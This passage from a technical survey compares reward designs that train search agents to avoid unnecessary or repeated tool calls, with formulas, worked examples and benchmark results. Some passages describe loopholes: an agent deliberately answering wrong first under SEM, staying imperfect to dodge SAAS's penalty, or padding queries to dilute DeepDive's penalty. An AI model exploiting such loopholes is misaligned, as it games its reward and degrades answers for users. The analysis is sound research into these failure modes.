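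### Trying the question without tools

A reference taken from the agent's own successes can also be too high. If every attempt starts with a search, as is common after outcome-only training, the lowest call count in the group is at least 1, even for a question that the agent could answer from memory. Several methods therefore make the agent attempt some questions with its tools disabled.

SAAS, the method of Tang and colleagues, makes four attempts with search disabled and four with search enabled. It then sorts the question into one of three classes and charges fully correct answers accordingly:

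| Class | Evidence | Charge for N searches |
|---|---|---|
| No search needed | At least two of the four attempts without search are correct | αN |
| Search needed | No attempt without search is correct, but at least one with search is | α max(0, N − N_min) |
| Undetermined | Anything else | None |

Here α is 0.05, and N_min is the fewest searches in any correct attempt with search enabled. The agent first learns from answer quality alone, and the charges begin when its validation score stops improving. An agent charged from the start searched less (0.95 times per question instead of 1.13) but was also less accurate (40.9% instead of 45.8%).

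Compared with outcome-only GRPO, SAAS cut searches by 43% to 67% on three models and lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points. With the 7B model, searches fell from 2.94 to 0.97 per question. Among questions whose answers the agent already knew, the share on which it searched fell from 100% to 45.9%. Accuracy on the three sets of simpler questions changed by at most 0.6 points. Although the classes reduced the harm to hard questions, accuracy still fell by 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue, another set of questions that need several facts.

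Two details of SAAS weaken its incentive to avoid unnecessary searches. Tang and colleagues normalise rewards separately for attempts with and without search, so the penalty cancels out if all four attempts with search receive it equally, even when the other four succeeded without searching. The penalty also applies only to perfect answers, while imperfect ones earn partial credit for word overlap. On a question that needs no search, the perfect answer "Order of Saint Augustine" scores 0.85 after three searches, while "Catholic Order of Saint Augustine" scores 0.89 because its extra word makes it imperfect and therefore exempt from the penalty.

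EAPO, from Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, samples 16 attempts per question and disables tools in at least two. Its agents can search and run Python code. If d is the share of wrong attempts in the group and c_min is the fewest calls in a correct one, an attempt with c calls has its reward multiplied by

$$d + (1 - d)\, e^{-\beta (c - c_{\min})}$$

where β was 1 in the main experiments. The factor for a correct answer depends heavily on how many other attempts succeeded:

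| Correct attempts out of 16 | No excess calls | One excess call | Three excess calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Even three excess calls add only a small penalty on a question the agent rarely gets right, and the penalty becomes severe only when the agent succeeds almost every time.

The paper reports relative gains over GRPO of 10.45% for a 3B Qwen model and 7.27% for a 7B one, or about 4.7 and 3.9 points, averaged over five mathematics and four search benchmarks. Both models made 18.33% fewer calls than with GRPO. Nearly all of the 7B model's reduction came from search questions, where calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08. Its calls on mathematics barely changed (0.96 to 0.99).

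EAPO also gives extra training weight to words the model was unsure about when it answered correctly, and to words it was confident about when it answered wrongly. In an ablation that kept this weighting but removed the penalty, the 7B agent made 3.49 calls per HotpotQA question instead of 1.99, and its F1 score fell from 54.1 to 51.2. The penalty therefore accounted for most of the reduction in searches, and the extra searches made without it did not improve the answers.

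In *SEM*, Sha, Cui and Wang (2025) test the agent's memory in each attempt by making it write a preliminary answer before it searches. If that answer is correct, the agent earns the answer's F1 score if it stops there and nothing if it searches anyway. If the answer is wrong, the agent can still search and earn the F1 score of a second answer.

This reward does not penalize a search that follows a wrong answer, so the agent can get a higher expected reward by giving a wrong answer first on purpose. Suppose the agent would be right 90% of the time from memory and 95% of the time after a search. Its expected reward is 0.90 if it gives its best answer without searching, and 0.95 if it deliberately answers wrong and then searches.

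Sha and colleagues trained on equal parts of MuSiQue, whose questions mostly need a search, and MMLU, whose exam questions mostly do not. Their 7B agent then searched on 97.4% of MuSiQue questions and 1.8% of MMLU questions, so it did not exploit the loophole on MMLU. But MMLU questions are multiple-choice, and the agent may have learned to skip the search when it sees that format, rather than when it knows the answer. It also searched on 97.5% of HotpotQA questions, although Tang and colleagues found that the same base model answered 28.3% of them without searching. On GSM8K, which was not in its training data, the agent searched on 14.6% of questions and scored 71.8%, while an agent trained with the ReSearch method never searched and scored 82.6%.

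AKBE, the method in the paper by Chen, Zong and colleagues, leaves the reward unchanged and gives the agent examples to imitate. For each question, the agent makes one set of attempts with tools and eight attempts without them. If any attempt without tools is correct, the method picks one such attempt as the example. If only attempts with tools are correct, it picks the one with the fewest calls. If every attempt is wrong, it picks nothing. The loss is

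$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} - \lambda \sum_{q} \log \pi_\theta(y_q^* \mid q)$$

where y*_q is the example for question q, and λ is now the weight on imitation, with the best results at 0.05. The second term makes the chosen attempt more likely. An attempt with extra calls loses nothing directly.

On questions that need several searches, the Qwen3-4B agent's calls fell from 3.16 to 2.60 and its accuracy rose from 45.4% to 46.8%. OTC made fewer calls on the same questions (2.06) but lost four points of accuracy. When Chen and colleagues kept only the examples without tools, accuracy fell to 43.6%. Even with the additional attempts, training steps took 15% less time on average than with GRPO, because attempts without tools are quick and the other attempts became shorter.

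### Labelled numbers of steps

Some datasets state how many steps a question takes, so a designer can read N* from the label. Hao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *DynaSearcher*, use these labels in a reward with two parts. One part scores the answer. The other is

$$r_{\text{gain}} = \alpha\,(r_{\text{recall}} - r_{\text{penalty}}), \qquad r_{\text{penalty}} = \max(\beta,\; 1 - \gamma^{\,t - i})$$

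where r_recall is the share of the relevant documents that the agent retrieved, t is its number of searches, and i is the labelled number of steps, or hops. With the invented values γ = 0.9 and β = −0.1, a question with two hops gives these penalties:

| Searches | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

An agent that searches fewer times than the label specifies earns a small bonus, limited by β. Each additional excess search adds less to the penalty, which never exceeds 1. The bonus and penalty apply whether or not the answer is correct, but the agent also loses reward if it stops before finding the relevant documents, which discourages giving up early.

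DynaSearcher's 7B agent reached an average F1 of 58.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 54.4 for ReSearch and 53.2 for Search-R1. With a 32B model, the averages were 67.7, 62.5 and 60.3. Hao and colleagues also gave their agent a database of facts about people, places and things as a second source of information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

The label is based on the question and doesn't reflect what the agent already knows. An agent that can answer a two-hop question from memory still gets a higher reward for searching twice and retrieving both documents than for answering without searching. A label can also be too low when a search engine needs several tries to return the right page.

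Labels are also scarce. MuSiQue builds its questions by chaining simpler ones, so the number of hops is known. Natural Questions consists of queries from real users, which come with no hop count. Ye and colleagues produce their labels with a language model, which reduces a successful trajectory to its essential steps and lists the evidence those steps must find. This removes the need for human annotation but requires a successful trajectory for every question. The filters were also strict, passing 1,825 of about 64,000 candidates.

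### Lucky guesses

A correct guess without tools can make a question look as if it needs none. The risk depends on how many attempts the agent makes without tools and how many of them must succeed. If attempts are independent, the chance that guessing alone produces this mistake is as follows:

| Method | Attempts without tools | Correct ones required | Risk if guesses are right 10% of the time | Risk if right 50% of the time |
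|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAAS | 4 | 2 | 5% | 69% |
| EAPO | 2 (the minimum) | 1 | 19% | 75% |
| AKBE | 8 | 1 | 57% | Over 99% |

A threshold of two protects SAAS well against lucky guesses on questions with many possible answers, but not on yes-or-no questions. OTC does not force any attempts without tools, so a lucky guess is less likely. When one does occur, it lowers the reference for the rest of training.

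The harm from a mistake also differs between methods. In EAPO, the penalty for one excess call is 8% on a question where only two of 16 attempts succeed, so a false minimum matters little. In AKBE, a lucky guess adds one example with a small weight, which may explain why AKBE gained accuracy despite its high risk of mistakes. When Chen and colleagues raised the weight above 0.2, accuracy fell sharply.

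Tang and colleagues tested thresholds from one to four in SAAS. Accuracy was 43.1% at one, 45.8% at two, 43.7% at three and 43.0% at four. The lower accuracy at one fits the argument about guesses. The drop at three and four is harder to explain, because a stricter threshold exempts more questions from the penalty on every search. Differences between training runs could explain part of the pattern.

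### References that move with the agent

Ye and colleagues object to any reference call count taken from the agent's own attempts. In their view, the number of calls a task requires does not depend on the agent, so the agent's behaviour should not determine it. Under OTC, each success with fewer calls than the previous best lowers n and raises the penalty on attempts that matched it. The agent then makes fewer calls, which creates more chances to lower n again.

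Ye and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter OTC agent stopped using tools almost entirely. After step 300 it averaged 0.01 calls per attempt, and in a longer run its success rate in training fell too. The 4B and 9B agents did not collapse. Ye and colleagues explain that such an agent may not recover because, once every attempt in a group makes no calls, the group has no attempt with tools that could earn a higher reward.

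Tang and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the charge should follow what the agent currently knows, because their agent learned to answer more questions from memory during training. When they fixed the classes using the untrained model, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 42.8%. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on AKBE, using examples from an agent that had already finished training, and accuracy on questions that need several searches fell from 46.8% to 45.8%.

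These results support updating an estimate of what the agent knows, but they provide less evidence about a fixed estimate of how many steps a task takes. The collapse of OTC is not clear evidence against moving references, because CARE-PO, the method Ye and colleagues propose, differs from OTC in several ways.

### A fixed budget and a choice of effort

CARE-PO gives each training task a budget B, the number of essential steps in the shortened trajectory, and never changes it. The reward is

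$$R = \big[c + (1 - c)\, b\, \text{Cov}\big]\big[1 + 0.5 \tanh(\gamma(1 - u))\big], \qquad u = \frac{S}{B} + (1 - \text{Cov})$$

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, Cov is the share of the listed evidence that the agent found, and S is the number of calls, with exact repeats counted twice. A failed attempt earns partial credit for evidence, but b is small enough that it always scores below a success.

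The user chooses the level of tool use by adding a tag for low or high effort to the prompt. In training, each attempt gets one of the two tags or none at random, and the tag sets γ. Near the budget, a call costs 2.25 times as much under low effort as under high effort. For a task with a budget of four, a correct attempt that finds all the evidence scores:

| Calls | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
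| 2 | 1.32 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

The budget is a midpoint, so the agent can still gain by using fewer calls than it allows. An agent that answers correctly without any calls has found no evidence and scores 1.00 under both tags. This limits the reward for lucky guesses, but also for real knowledge. An agent that already knows the answer earns more by making two calls to collect the evidence than by answering at once.

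Each group also includes the successful trajectory used to set the budget. If every attempt fails without making a call, that trajectory raises the group mean and gives the failures a negative advantage. Attempts without calls stayed rare, at no more than 2.2% near the end of training for all three model sizes.

Ye and colleagues trained on 300 tasks and tested on 165 questions from GAIA. Each cell gives accuracy and calls per question.

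| Model | Untrained | OTC | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5%, 8.27 | 28.1%, 4.14 | 31.9%, 5.01 | 31.9%, 7.60 |
| 9B | 40.2%, 8.26 | 40.6%, 5.01 | 39.8%, 3.42 | 43.8%, 4.44 |
| 27B | 51.3%, 10.66 | 52.1%, 5.57 | 57.4%, 5.20 | 54.7%, 6.12 |

The OTC figures for the 27B model come from before its collapse. High effort led to more calls at every size but improved accuracy only for the 9B model. The extra calls made no difference to accuracy at 4B, and at 27B the low setting was more accurate. The tag therefore lets the user control the number of calls, but more calls do not necessarily produce better answers.

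Over half of the 9B agent's reduction in calls at low effort came from attempts that had previously run to the limit of 20 calls, and nearly all of those attempts had failed. Shorter questions had fewer wasted calls to remove. The 9B agent's accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 75.8% before training to 70.4% at high effort and 63.2% at low effort, while OTC scored 70.6%. Ye and colleagues explain that most of these questions need only two steps, so cutting calls soon removes necessary ones. The training tasks may have contributed, because they all had budgets of three to five calls.

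## Requiring each query to differ from earlier ones

A reward based on the number of calls does not distinguish a repeated search from a new one. Several designers therefore compare each query with earlier ones and penalize those that are too similar. Some rules look for exact string matches, some count shared words or letters, and others compare meaning. A looser comparison catches more reworded queries, but it also penalizes more searches that the agent needs.

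### Identical strings

An exact-match rule penalizes a query only when it is identical to an earlier one. On a fixed collection of documents, the rule almost never penalizes a useful search, because the same query returns the same pages.

*SAGE* (2025) trains a model to rewrite a user's query before it goes to a search engine. The reward depends on how well the engine then ranks the relevant documents. Modern engines already do well on the original query, so the model learned to copy it. To discourage this, *SAGE* subtracts a fixed amount from the reward when the rewrite is identical to the original. The model can avoid this penalty by changing one word, and it applies even when the original query was the best one available.

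Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, apply an equality check to every kind of tool call. Their method, RLTR, trains a planner that decides which searches and calculations to make, and a separate model then writes the answer. For a trajectory in the correct format, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{comp}} - \lambda\,(\text{repeated calls}) - \mu\,(\text{invalid calls})$$

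where R_comp is the share of judgements in which another language model finds that the planner made all the calls the question needed. On the team's own test set, the 8-billion-parameter planner made a complete set of calls on 82.7% of normal questions and 54.5% of hard ones. An agent trained on the quality of its final answer reached 69.6% and 44.4%. No experiment removes the repetition penalty alone, so its share of this gain is unknown. The number of calls rose during training with PPO and grew much less with GRPO. A rise is unsurprising, because the main term pays for gathering more information and a new query costs nothing.

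In *SimRec* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent recommends products to a simulated user, who can reject a suggestion and explain what is wrong with it. The reward compares the agent's best-scoring query before the first such correction with its best-scoring query afterwards, and subtracts a fixed amount if the two are identical after normalisation. The penalty targets agents that ignore feedback, but it applies at most once per conversation. Because only the best-scoring queries are compared, an agent can repeat its old query without penalty if it also sends a new one that scores higher, but it is penalised even after trying several new queries if the repeated one scores best.

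### Shared words

Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepDive*, penalize partial overlap. They trained agents with 9 and 32 billion parameters for questions like those in BrowseComp, a benchmark that describes each answer so vaguely that people can need hours to find it. The penalty treats a query as a set of words and uses the Jaccard measure, shared words divided by all different words:

$$\text{sim}(q_i, q_j) = \frac{|q_i \cap q_j|}{|q_i \cup q_j|}$$

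For a trajectory with T queries, S is the mean similarity over all pairs, and the reward subtracts a tenth of it:

$$S = \frac{1}{T(T-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \text{sim}(q_i, q_j), \qquad R = r - 0.1\,S$$

Here r is 1 if the answer is correct and every step has the required format, and 0 otherwise. S is 0 when no two queries share a word and 1 when all are identical. A trajectory with r = 1 therefore scores at least 0.9 and any other scores at most 0, so even with the penalty, a wrong answer never scores above a correct one in the required format.

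Suppose a question asks whether Lyon or Marseille had more inhabitants in 2020, and the agent sends three queries:

- A: "population of Lyon 2020"
- B: "how many people live in Lyon"
- C: "population of Marseille 2020"

| Pair | Shared words | Different words in total | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| A and C | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| B and C | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The mean is 0.24, so a correct answer scores 0.976. Query B is wasteful because it may well return the same pages as A, yet the two share only the word "Lyon". Most of the penalty comes from A and C, the two searches the agent needs. Without query B, the mean would be 0.60 and the score 0.940, so the wasted search raises the reward by 0.036.

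The same error affects any question that requires the agent to check a list of candidates. If it sends "birthplace of" followed by ten different surnames, every pair of queries shares two of their four distinct words and S is 0.5, although all ten ask for different facts. The agent can lower the penalty by wording each query differently, but this doesn't improve the search.

### How an average dilutes a repeat

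The example with query B reflects a general property of the mean. If an agent sends one exact repeat among queries that otherwise share no words, only one pair out of T(T − 1)/2 has a similarity above zero:

| Queries | Mean similarity | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.0022 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

Adding a query that shares no words with the others multiplies S by (T − 1)/(T + 1). Adding one irrelevant search to five queries therefore cuts the penalty by a third. Unrelated queries also reduce the penalty for loops. An agent that sends one query ten times and ten unrelated queries has wasted nearly half its searches, but S is only 0.24 and the penalty is 0.024.

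The penalty therefore gives an agent no general reason to search less, because the agent can lower it either by removing a repeated query or by adding unrelated ones. The penalty also covers only search queries. The agent can open web pages and click on results too, but opening the same page again adds nothing to S.

### Groups in which every answer is wrong

The penalty applies whether or not the answer is correct. If every trajectory in a group fails, r is 0 for all of them and their rewards differ only through S. For example, four failed trajectories with S at 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30 receive rewards from −0.01 to −0.03, and after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The division cancels the coefficient of 0.1, as it would any penalty weight when the other rewards are equal. But in a group of 16 with one correct answer, a difference of 0.2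 in S changes the advantage by only about 0.08.

Groups with no correct answer were probably common in DeepDive's training. Lu and colleagues sampled 16 trajectories per question and trained on questions that GPT-4o, with basic search tools, had failed in all four attempts. If an agent answers a question correctly 5% of the time, 44% of its groups contain no correct answer. If it answers correctly 10% of the time, the share is 19%.

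The missing gate does less harm here than with a per-call penalty. The agent learns to vary its queries, which is reasonable when nothing has worked, rather than to give up early. But the trajectory with the least overlap may also be the one whose queries are furthest from the subject. A trajectory with a single query also has no pairs of queries to compare. If the software sets S to 0 in that case, an agent that gives up after one search gets the best reward in the group.

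### What the DeepDive runs measured

Lu and colleagues trained agents with and without the penalty and tested them every 40 steps on 266 BrowseComp questions. Late in training, the penalty raised accuracy by about 20% and reduced tool calls by roughly 14%. The 20% must be a relative figure, because the full 32-billion-parameter agent answered only 12.0% of the questions correctly. The gain is therefore about two percentage points, or five questions, which is about the same size as the sampling error of a 12% score on 266 questions. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than that suggests, because both agents were tested on the same questions at several checkpoints, but it is still weak evidence that the penalty improves accuracy.

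The 14% is a comparison with training without the penalty. Over training as a whole, calls still rose:

| Benchmark | Calls before reinforcement learning | Calls after |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, 266 questions | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.1 | 24.9 |
| Xbench-DeepSearch | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| SEAL-0 | 13.0 | 14.5 |

Accuracy rose on all four benchmarks, by between 0.3 and 10.7 points, and Lu and colleagues regard the extra calls as deeper search. But they also list "over-search" as a remaining fault, which they attribute to training mainly on difficult questions. Another result suggests that many of the calls were unproductive. When the agent attempted each question eight times, choosing the answer that took the fewest calls raised accuracy from 12.0% to 24.8%, compared with 18.8% for choosing the most frequent answer. They attribute this to the agent stopping early when it is confident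 and continuing to search when it is not.

### Rewarding the share of distinct queries

Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, combine the Jaccard measure with a threshold and a correctness gate. Their agent searches text in several languages by running shell commands on the files themselves, without a search engine. If two commands have a similarity above the threshold, the reward counts them as one. With n commands, of which n_d remain after this merging, a correct answer earns a bonus of

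$$\lambda_r \, \frac{n_d}{n}$$

and a wrong answer earns no bonus. A repeat is harder to dilute here than in DeepDive. One repeat among ten commands lowers the ratio by 0.1, while it would raise the mean pairwise similarity by only 0.022. The threshold still confuses a changed name with a repeat if it is set low enough. At any value below 0.6, it would merge the queries about Lyon and Marseille.

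Removing the bonus from a 9-billion-parameter agent had a large effect:

| Measure | With bonus | Without bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated commands | 4.89% | 22.33% |
| Commands per question | 2.56 | 5.51 |
| Turns per question | 1.36 | 2.27 |
| Exact match | 40.64% | 39.79% |

This evidence is more direct than DeepDive's because Qi and colleagues measured repetition as well as total calls. Rewording cannot mainly explain the lower repetition rate, since an agent that only reworded its commands would have sent just as many. In a version of the agent that lacked another component of the method, the bonus raised exact match from 37.07% to 38.97%.

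However, most of the commands that disappeared were not repeats. With the bonus, repeated commands fell from roughly 1.2 to 0.1 per question and distinct commands from about 4.3 to 2.4, estimated by multiplying the averages. This is probably because a trajectory with one command always earns the full bonus, and a second command can only keep the ratio at 1 or lower it. A reward for distinct queries can therefore also mildly discourage any query after the first.

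As with other gated terms, this one does not penalize a loop in a failed attempt, although a separate penalty on trajectory length still applies. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead uses similarity to limit which searches can have their negative advantage softened. A step gets no softening if its reasoning is more than 50% similar to that of an earlier step, as measured by word-level edit distance, or if its results overlap too much with earlier ones. Without this rule, an agent could repeat a search and get the softening each time.

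### Counting valid queries

SE-Search, the method of Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SE-Search*, rewards a number of queries instead of a degree of similarity. It counts what the paper calls atomic queries, which are short and differ from one another. A query counts as valid if its length is within set limits and it is sufficiently different from the valid queries before it. The test of difference compares letters:

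$$\text{ratio}(q_i, q_j) = \frac{2 \times \text{matching characters}}{|q_i| + |q_j|} \leq 0.3$$

where |q| is the length of a query in characters, and the matching characters come from segments that appear in both queries in the same order. The upper length limit is 120 characters. The lower limit is 20 in the main text and 10 in the appendix, a discrepancy that decides whether "Villanova founders", at 18 characters, counts.

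If N is the number of valid queries, the query reward is

$$R_{\text{query}} = \begin{cases} -\max(1, N) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \min(5, N) & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The sign changes because the agent should search less on questions it already answers correctly and more on those it gets wrong. The total reward includes this term with a weight of 0.01, which fades along a cosine curve to zero over the first 150 training steps. At the start, the amounts are as follows:

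| Valid queries | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| 3 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| 5 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

A fading weight makes sense for a term meant to shape early exploration and then leave the agent to optimise its answers. But the fading has little effect in GRPO groups whose trajectories otherwise earn equal rewards, because normalisation cancels the weight until the weight is almost zero.

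The formula gives agents an incentive to send different queries only in failed attempts. When the answer is correct, it penalises variety more than repetition. An agent that answers correctly after three different queries loses 0.03, while one that sends the same query three times loses 0.01, because only one query counts. A query that is too long to be valid also adds no penalty.

The limit of 0.3 is also very strict for comparing letters, since any two English phrases share some letters in the same order. "Population of Lyon 2020" has a ratio of about 0.4 with "how many people live in Lyon" and about 0.75 with "population of Marseille 2020", so both later queries would fail the test. This measure rejects the rewording that the Jaccard measure misses, but it also rejects the useful search about Marseille. The trained agent's queries had an average ratio of about 0.5, compared with 0.6 for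 AutoRefine, so many of them would not count as separate queries.

Li and colleagues tested the components of SE-Search by adding them one at a time to a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent and training each version for 200 steps. The table shows exact-match scores.

| Version | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.296 | 0.070 | 0.169 | 0.344 |
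| With written memory of useful facts | 0.315 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.363 |
| With memory and query reward | 0.365 | 0.163 | 0.371 | 0.394 |
| Full method | 0.374 | 0.177 | 0.328 | 0.410 |

The query reward added 3.1 points on average. Nearly all of the gain came from questions that need several facts, while scores on the three sets of simpler questions changed by −0.9 to +1.6 points. Bamboogle had the largest gain, 11 points, but it has only 125 questions, so that gain corresponds to about 14 questions.

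This ablation adds the length limits, the difference test, the change of sign and the fading weight together, so it does not isolate the effect of requiring queries to differ. The difference test probably contributed little, because it needs at least two queries to compare and the SE-Search agent rarely searched more than once. Its average fell from 1.53 searches per question to 1.32 over training. The length limits may have mattered more, since the agent's queries averaged about 50 characters, compared with about 90 for Search-R1. The agent's prompt also included an instruction not to repeat queries, which may have prevented some repeats before the reward had any effect.

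### Similar meaning

A program can recognise a paraphrase by converting each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and using the cosine of the angle between two embeddings as their similarity. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. The two queries about Lyon would get a high similarity although they share only one word, so this method closes the loophole in the Jaccard measure. The queries about Lyon and Marseille would probably get a high similarity too, because they ask for the same kind of fact about cities in the same country. The penalty would then still fall on sound searches.

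EVO-RAG, which Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduce, compares each query with its closest predecessor:

$$r_{\text{dup}} = -\max_{j < t} \cos(\mathbf{q}_t, \mathbf{q}_j)$$

Because the penalty uses the maximum similarity, an exact repeat gets −1 no matter how many unrelated queries surround it. But two queries about the same question nearly always have a cosine similarity above zero, so almost every search after the first receives some penalty.

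This term is one of seven, and their weights change as the agent works. Training has a discovery stage followed by a refinement stage, in which the weight on overlap rises from 0.5 at the first step to 1.2 at the limit of 20 steps, so that early searches can range widely and late ones have to add something. At step 10 the weight is 0.85, and a paraphrase with a cosine similarity of 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.77. A correct answer at that step earns only 0.55, but each search that returns a relevant document earns 0.75, even if an earlier search already found that document. The reward and penalty for a paraphrase that returns a known relevant page therefore roughly cancel, apart from the smaller penalties for steps and late searches.

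The penalty for late searches is meant to apply only to redundant ones. From 30% of the step limit onwards, it applies to any search whose r_dup is below zero. Related queries almost always meet that condition, so it amounts to a fixed penalty on every late search.

Ji and colleagues trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of actions of which one scored higher, so GRPO's rescaling does not arise. They tested several combinations of rewards on HotpotQA with an 8-billion-parameter model:

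| Rewards in training | Exact match | Steps per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 8.2 |
| Backtracking penalty, correct answer | 56.2% | 11.3 |
| Backtracking penalty, correct answer, overlap penalty | 56.9% | 10.1 |
| Retrieval bonus, overlap penalty | 55.0% | 13.4 |
| Backtracking penalty, cost per step | 55.4% | 9.0 |
| All seven | 57.6% | 10.4 |

Adding the overlap penalty to the first combination cut the number of steps by 11% and raised exact match by 0.7 points. The reduction in steps is the clearer result, because the accuracy gain is small enough to be variation between training runs. The same penalty combined with the retrieval bonus produced the longest trajectories. This fits the arithmetic above, since the bonus rewards the agent again for pages it has already found.

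The main reduction that EVO-RAG reports, 15% in retrieval depth, matches a comparison between two versions of its own method, in which changing the weights within each attempt cut the average from 11.5 steps to 9.8. The model trained without any of these rewards averaged 8.2 steps. EVO-RAG thus made the agent more accurate but increased the number of steps, and the overlap penalty removed part of that increase. In one example, the version with fixed weights ran several searches that paraphrased a question about the launch pad of Mars Pathfinder, while the version with rising weights needed two searches in total.

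Training can also reward dissimilar queries instead of penalizing similar ones. *O²-Searcher* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2025) averages 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of queries, then multiplies the result by a factor that is lower when the number of queries falls outside a preferred range. This limits what an agent can gain by adding irrelevant searches. The paper uses this reward only for open-ended questions, whose answers list several findings, and trains on plain correctness when a question has a single answer. This division is sensible because varied queries are more useful for covering several aspects of a subject than for finding a single date. The 3-billion-parameter agent scored an F1 of 0.22 on open-ended questions, compared with 0.04 for Search-R1. But its training also rewarded the format of the list and its match with reference findings, so the comparison does not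 isolate the effect of varied queries.

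## Judging a call by what it returned

A program that compares search results instead of wording can tell the searches about Lyon and Marseille apart and still catch a paraphrase that returns the same pages. Some designers therefore penalize the agent for retrieving results it has already seen, while others test whether the agent's answer depended on the results.

### Charging for documents already seen

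Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, keep a history of every document the agent has retrieved. They charge each round of search for the share of its results that were already in the history. If round t returns k documents and H is the history before that round, the charge is

$$P_t = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[d_j \in H_{t-1}]$$

If a search returns five documents and three of them appeared in earlier rounds, the penalty is 3/5 = 0.6. An exact repeat on a fixed collection returns only documents from earlier rounds, so its penalty is 1. The first search always has a penalty of 0.

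The reward for each round is G − P, where P is this penalty and G, the information gain, measures progress towards the documents that the dataset lists as necessary for the question. For each necessary document, a program records how similar the closest retrieved document has been so far, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on the words they share. G is the average improvement in these records.

To continue the example, suppose the question needs two documents. Earlier searches found the first, and the closest match to the second so far has a similarity of 0.2. If one of the two new documents reaches 0.9, the gain is (0 + 0.7)/2 = 0.35, and the round earns 0.35 − 0.60 = −0.25, even though it found the missing document. Leaving aside a further reward for well-chosen queries, the search increases the expected total reward only if it raises the expected score of the final answer, which is at most 1,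 by more than 0.25.

This penalty is large compared with the flat penalties of 0.02 to 0.1 per call in other designs. The gains over a whole trajectory cannot exceed 1, because each record can only rise from 0 to 1, while the penalty can reach 1 in every round after the first. It also applies whether or not the final answer is correct, so an agent that loops in a failed attempt is penalized for every repetition. Wang and colleagues train with PPO and attach each round's reward to the last token of that round, which makes it easier to link the penalty to the round that repeated earlier results.

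### What the StepSearch runs measured

The training data came from about 19,000 MuSiQue questions. GPT-4o wrote sub-questions, answers and search queries for each step, and queries were kept if they returned valid results from at least half of the search sources tried. The agent earns a further reward for queries that resemble the kept queries. In testing, each search returned three documents from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table gives exact-match scores for agents trained from base models.

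| Agent | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO on the answer alone | 0.223 | 0.225 | 0.090 | 0.176 |
| 3B, Search-R1 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.081 | 0.176 |
| 3B, StepSearch | 0.329 | 0.339 | 0.181 | 0.328 |
| 7B, PPO on the answer alone | 0.374 | 0.282 | 0.198 | 0.432 |
| 7B, Search-R1 | 0.432 | 0.350 | 0.206 | 0.430 |
| 7B, StepSearch | 0.380 | 0.385 | 0.216 | 0.467 |

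StepSearch did better on every benchmark except HotpotQA, where its 7B agent scored 5.2 points below Search-R1. That result is weak evidence against the method, because Search-R1 had trained on HotpotQA questions and on about nine times as many questions in total.

The ablation tests the redundancy charge more directly. With the 7B model, the scores were:

| Version | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
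|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.380 | 0.385 | 0.216 | 0.467 | 0.362 |
| No redundancy charge | 0.377 | 0.300 | 0.190 | 0.392 | 0.315 |
| No information gain | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.208 | 0.421 | 0.340 |
| Neither | 0.361 | 0.360 | 0.192 | 0.384 | 0.324 |

Removing the penalty alone lowered scores by 4.7 points on average, slightly more than removing both the penalty and the information gain. The results were different for the 3B model. PPO trained on the answer alone averaged 0.180. Adding only the penalty raised the average to 0.190, and adding only the information gain raised it to 0.298. Adding both raised it to 0.300, so the penalty made almost no difference once the information gain was included.

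The 7B runs kept the reward for well-chosen queries and the 3B runs did not, so the two sets are not quite comparable. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty does not help on its own but improves searching when the agent is also rewarded for information gain. Only the 7B results fit that conclusion. The ablation measured accuracy, response length and query quality, but not how many documents the agents retrieved again, so it does not show whether the penalty reduced repetition.

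### Overlapping image crops

An agent that zooms in on parts of an image can also retrieve the same thing twice. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* compares the region of each zoom with earlier regions of the same image, using the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A ratio of at least 0.90 counts as a repeat. The reward term is

$$R_{\text{crop}} = -\left(s_1 + \frac{s_2 + s_3}{2}\right)$$

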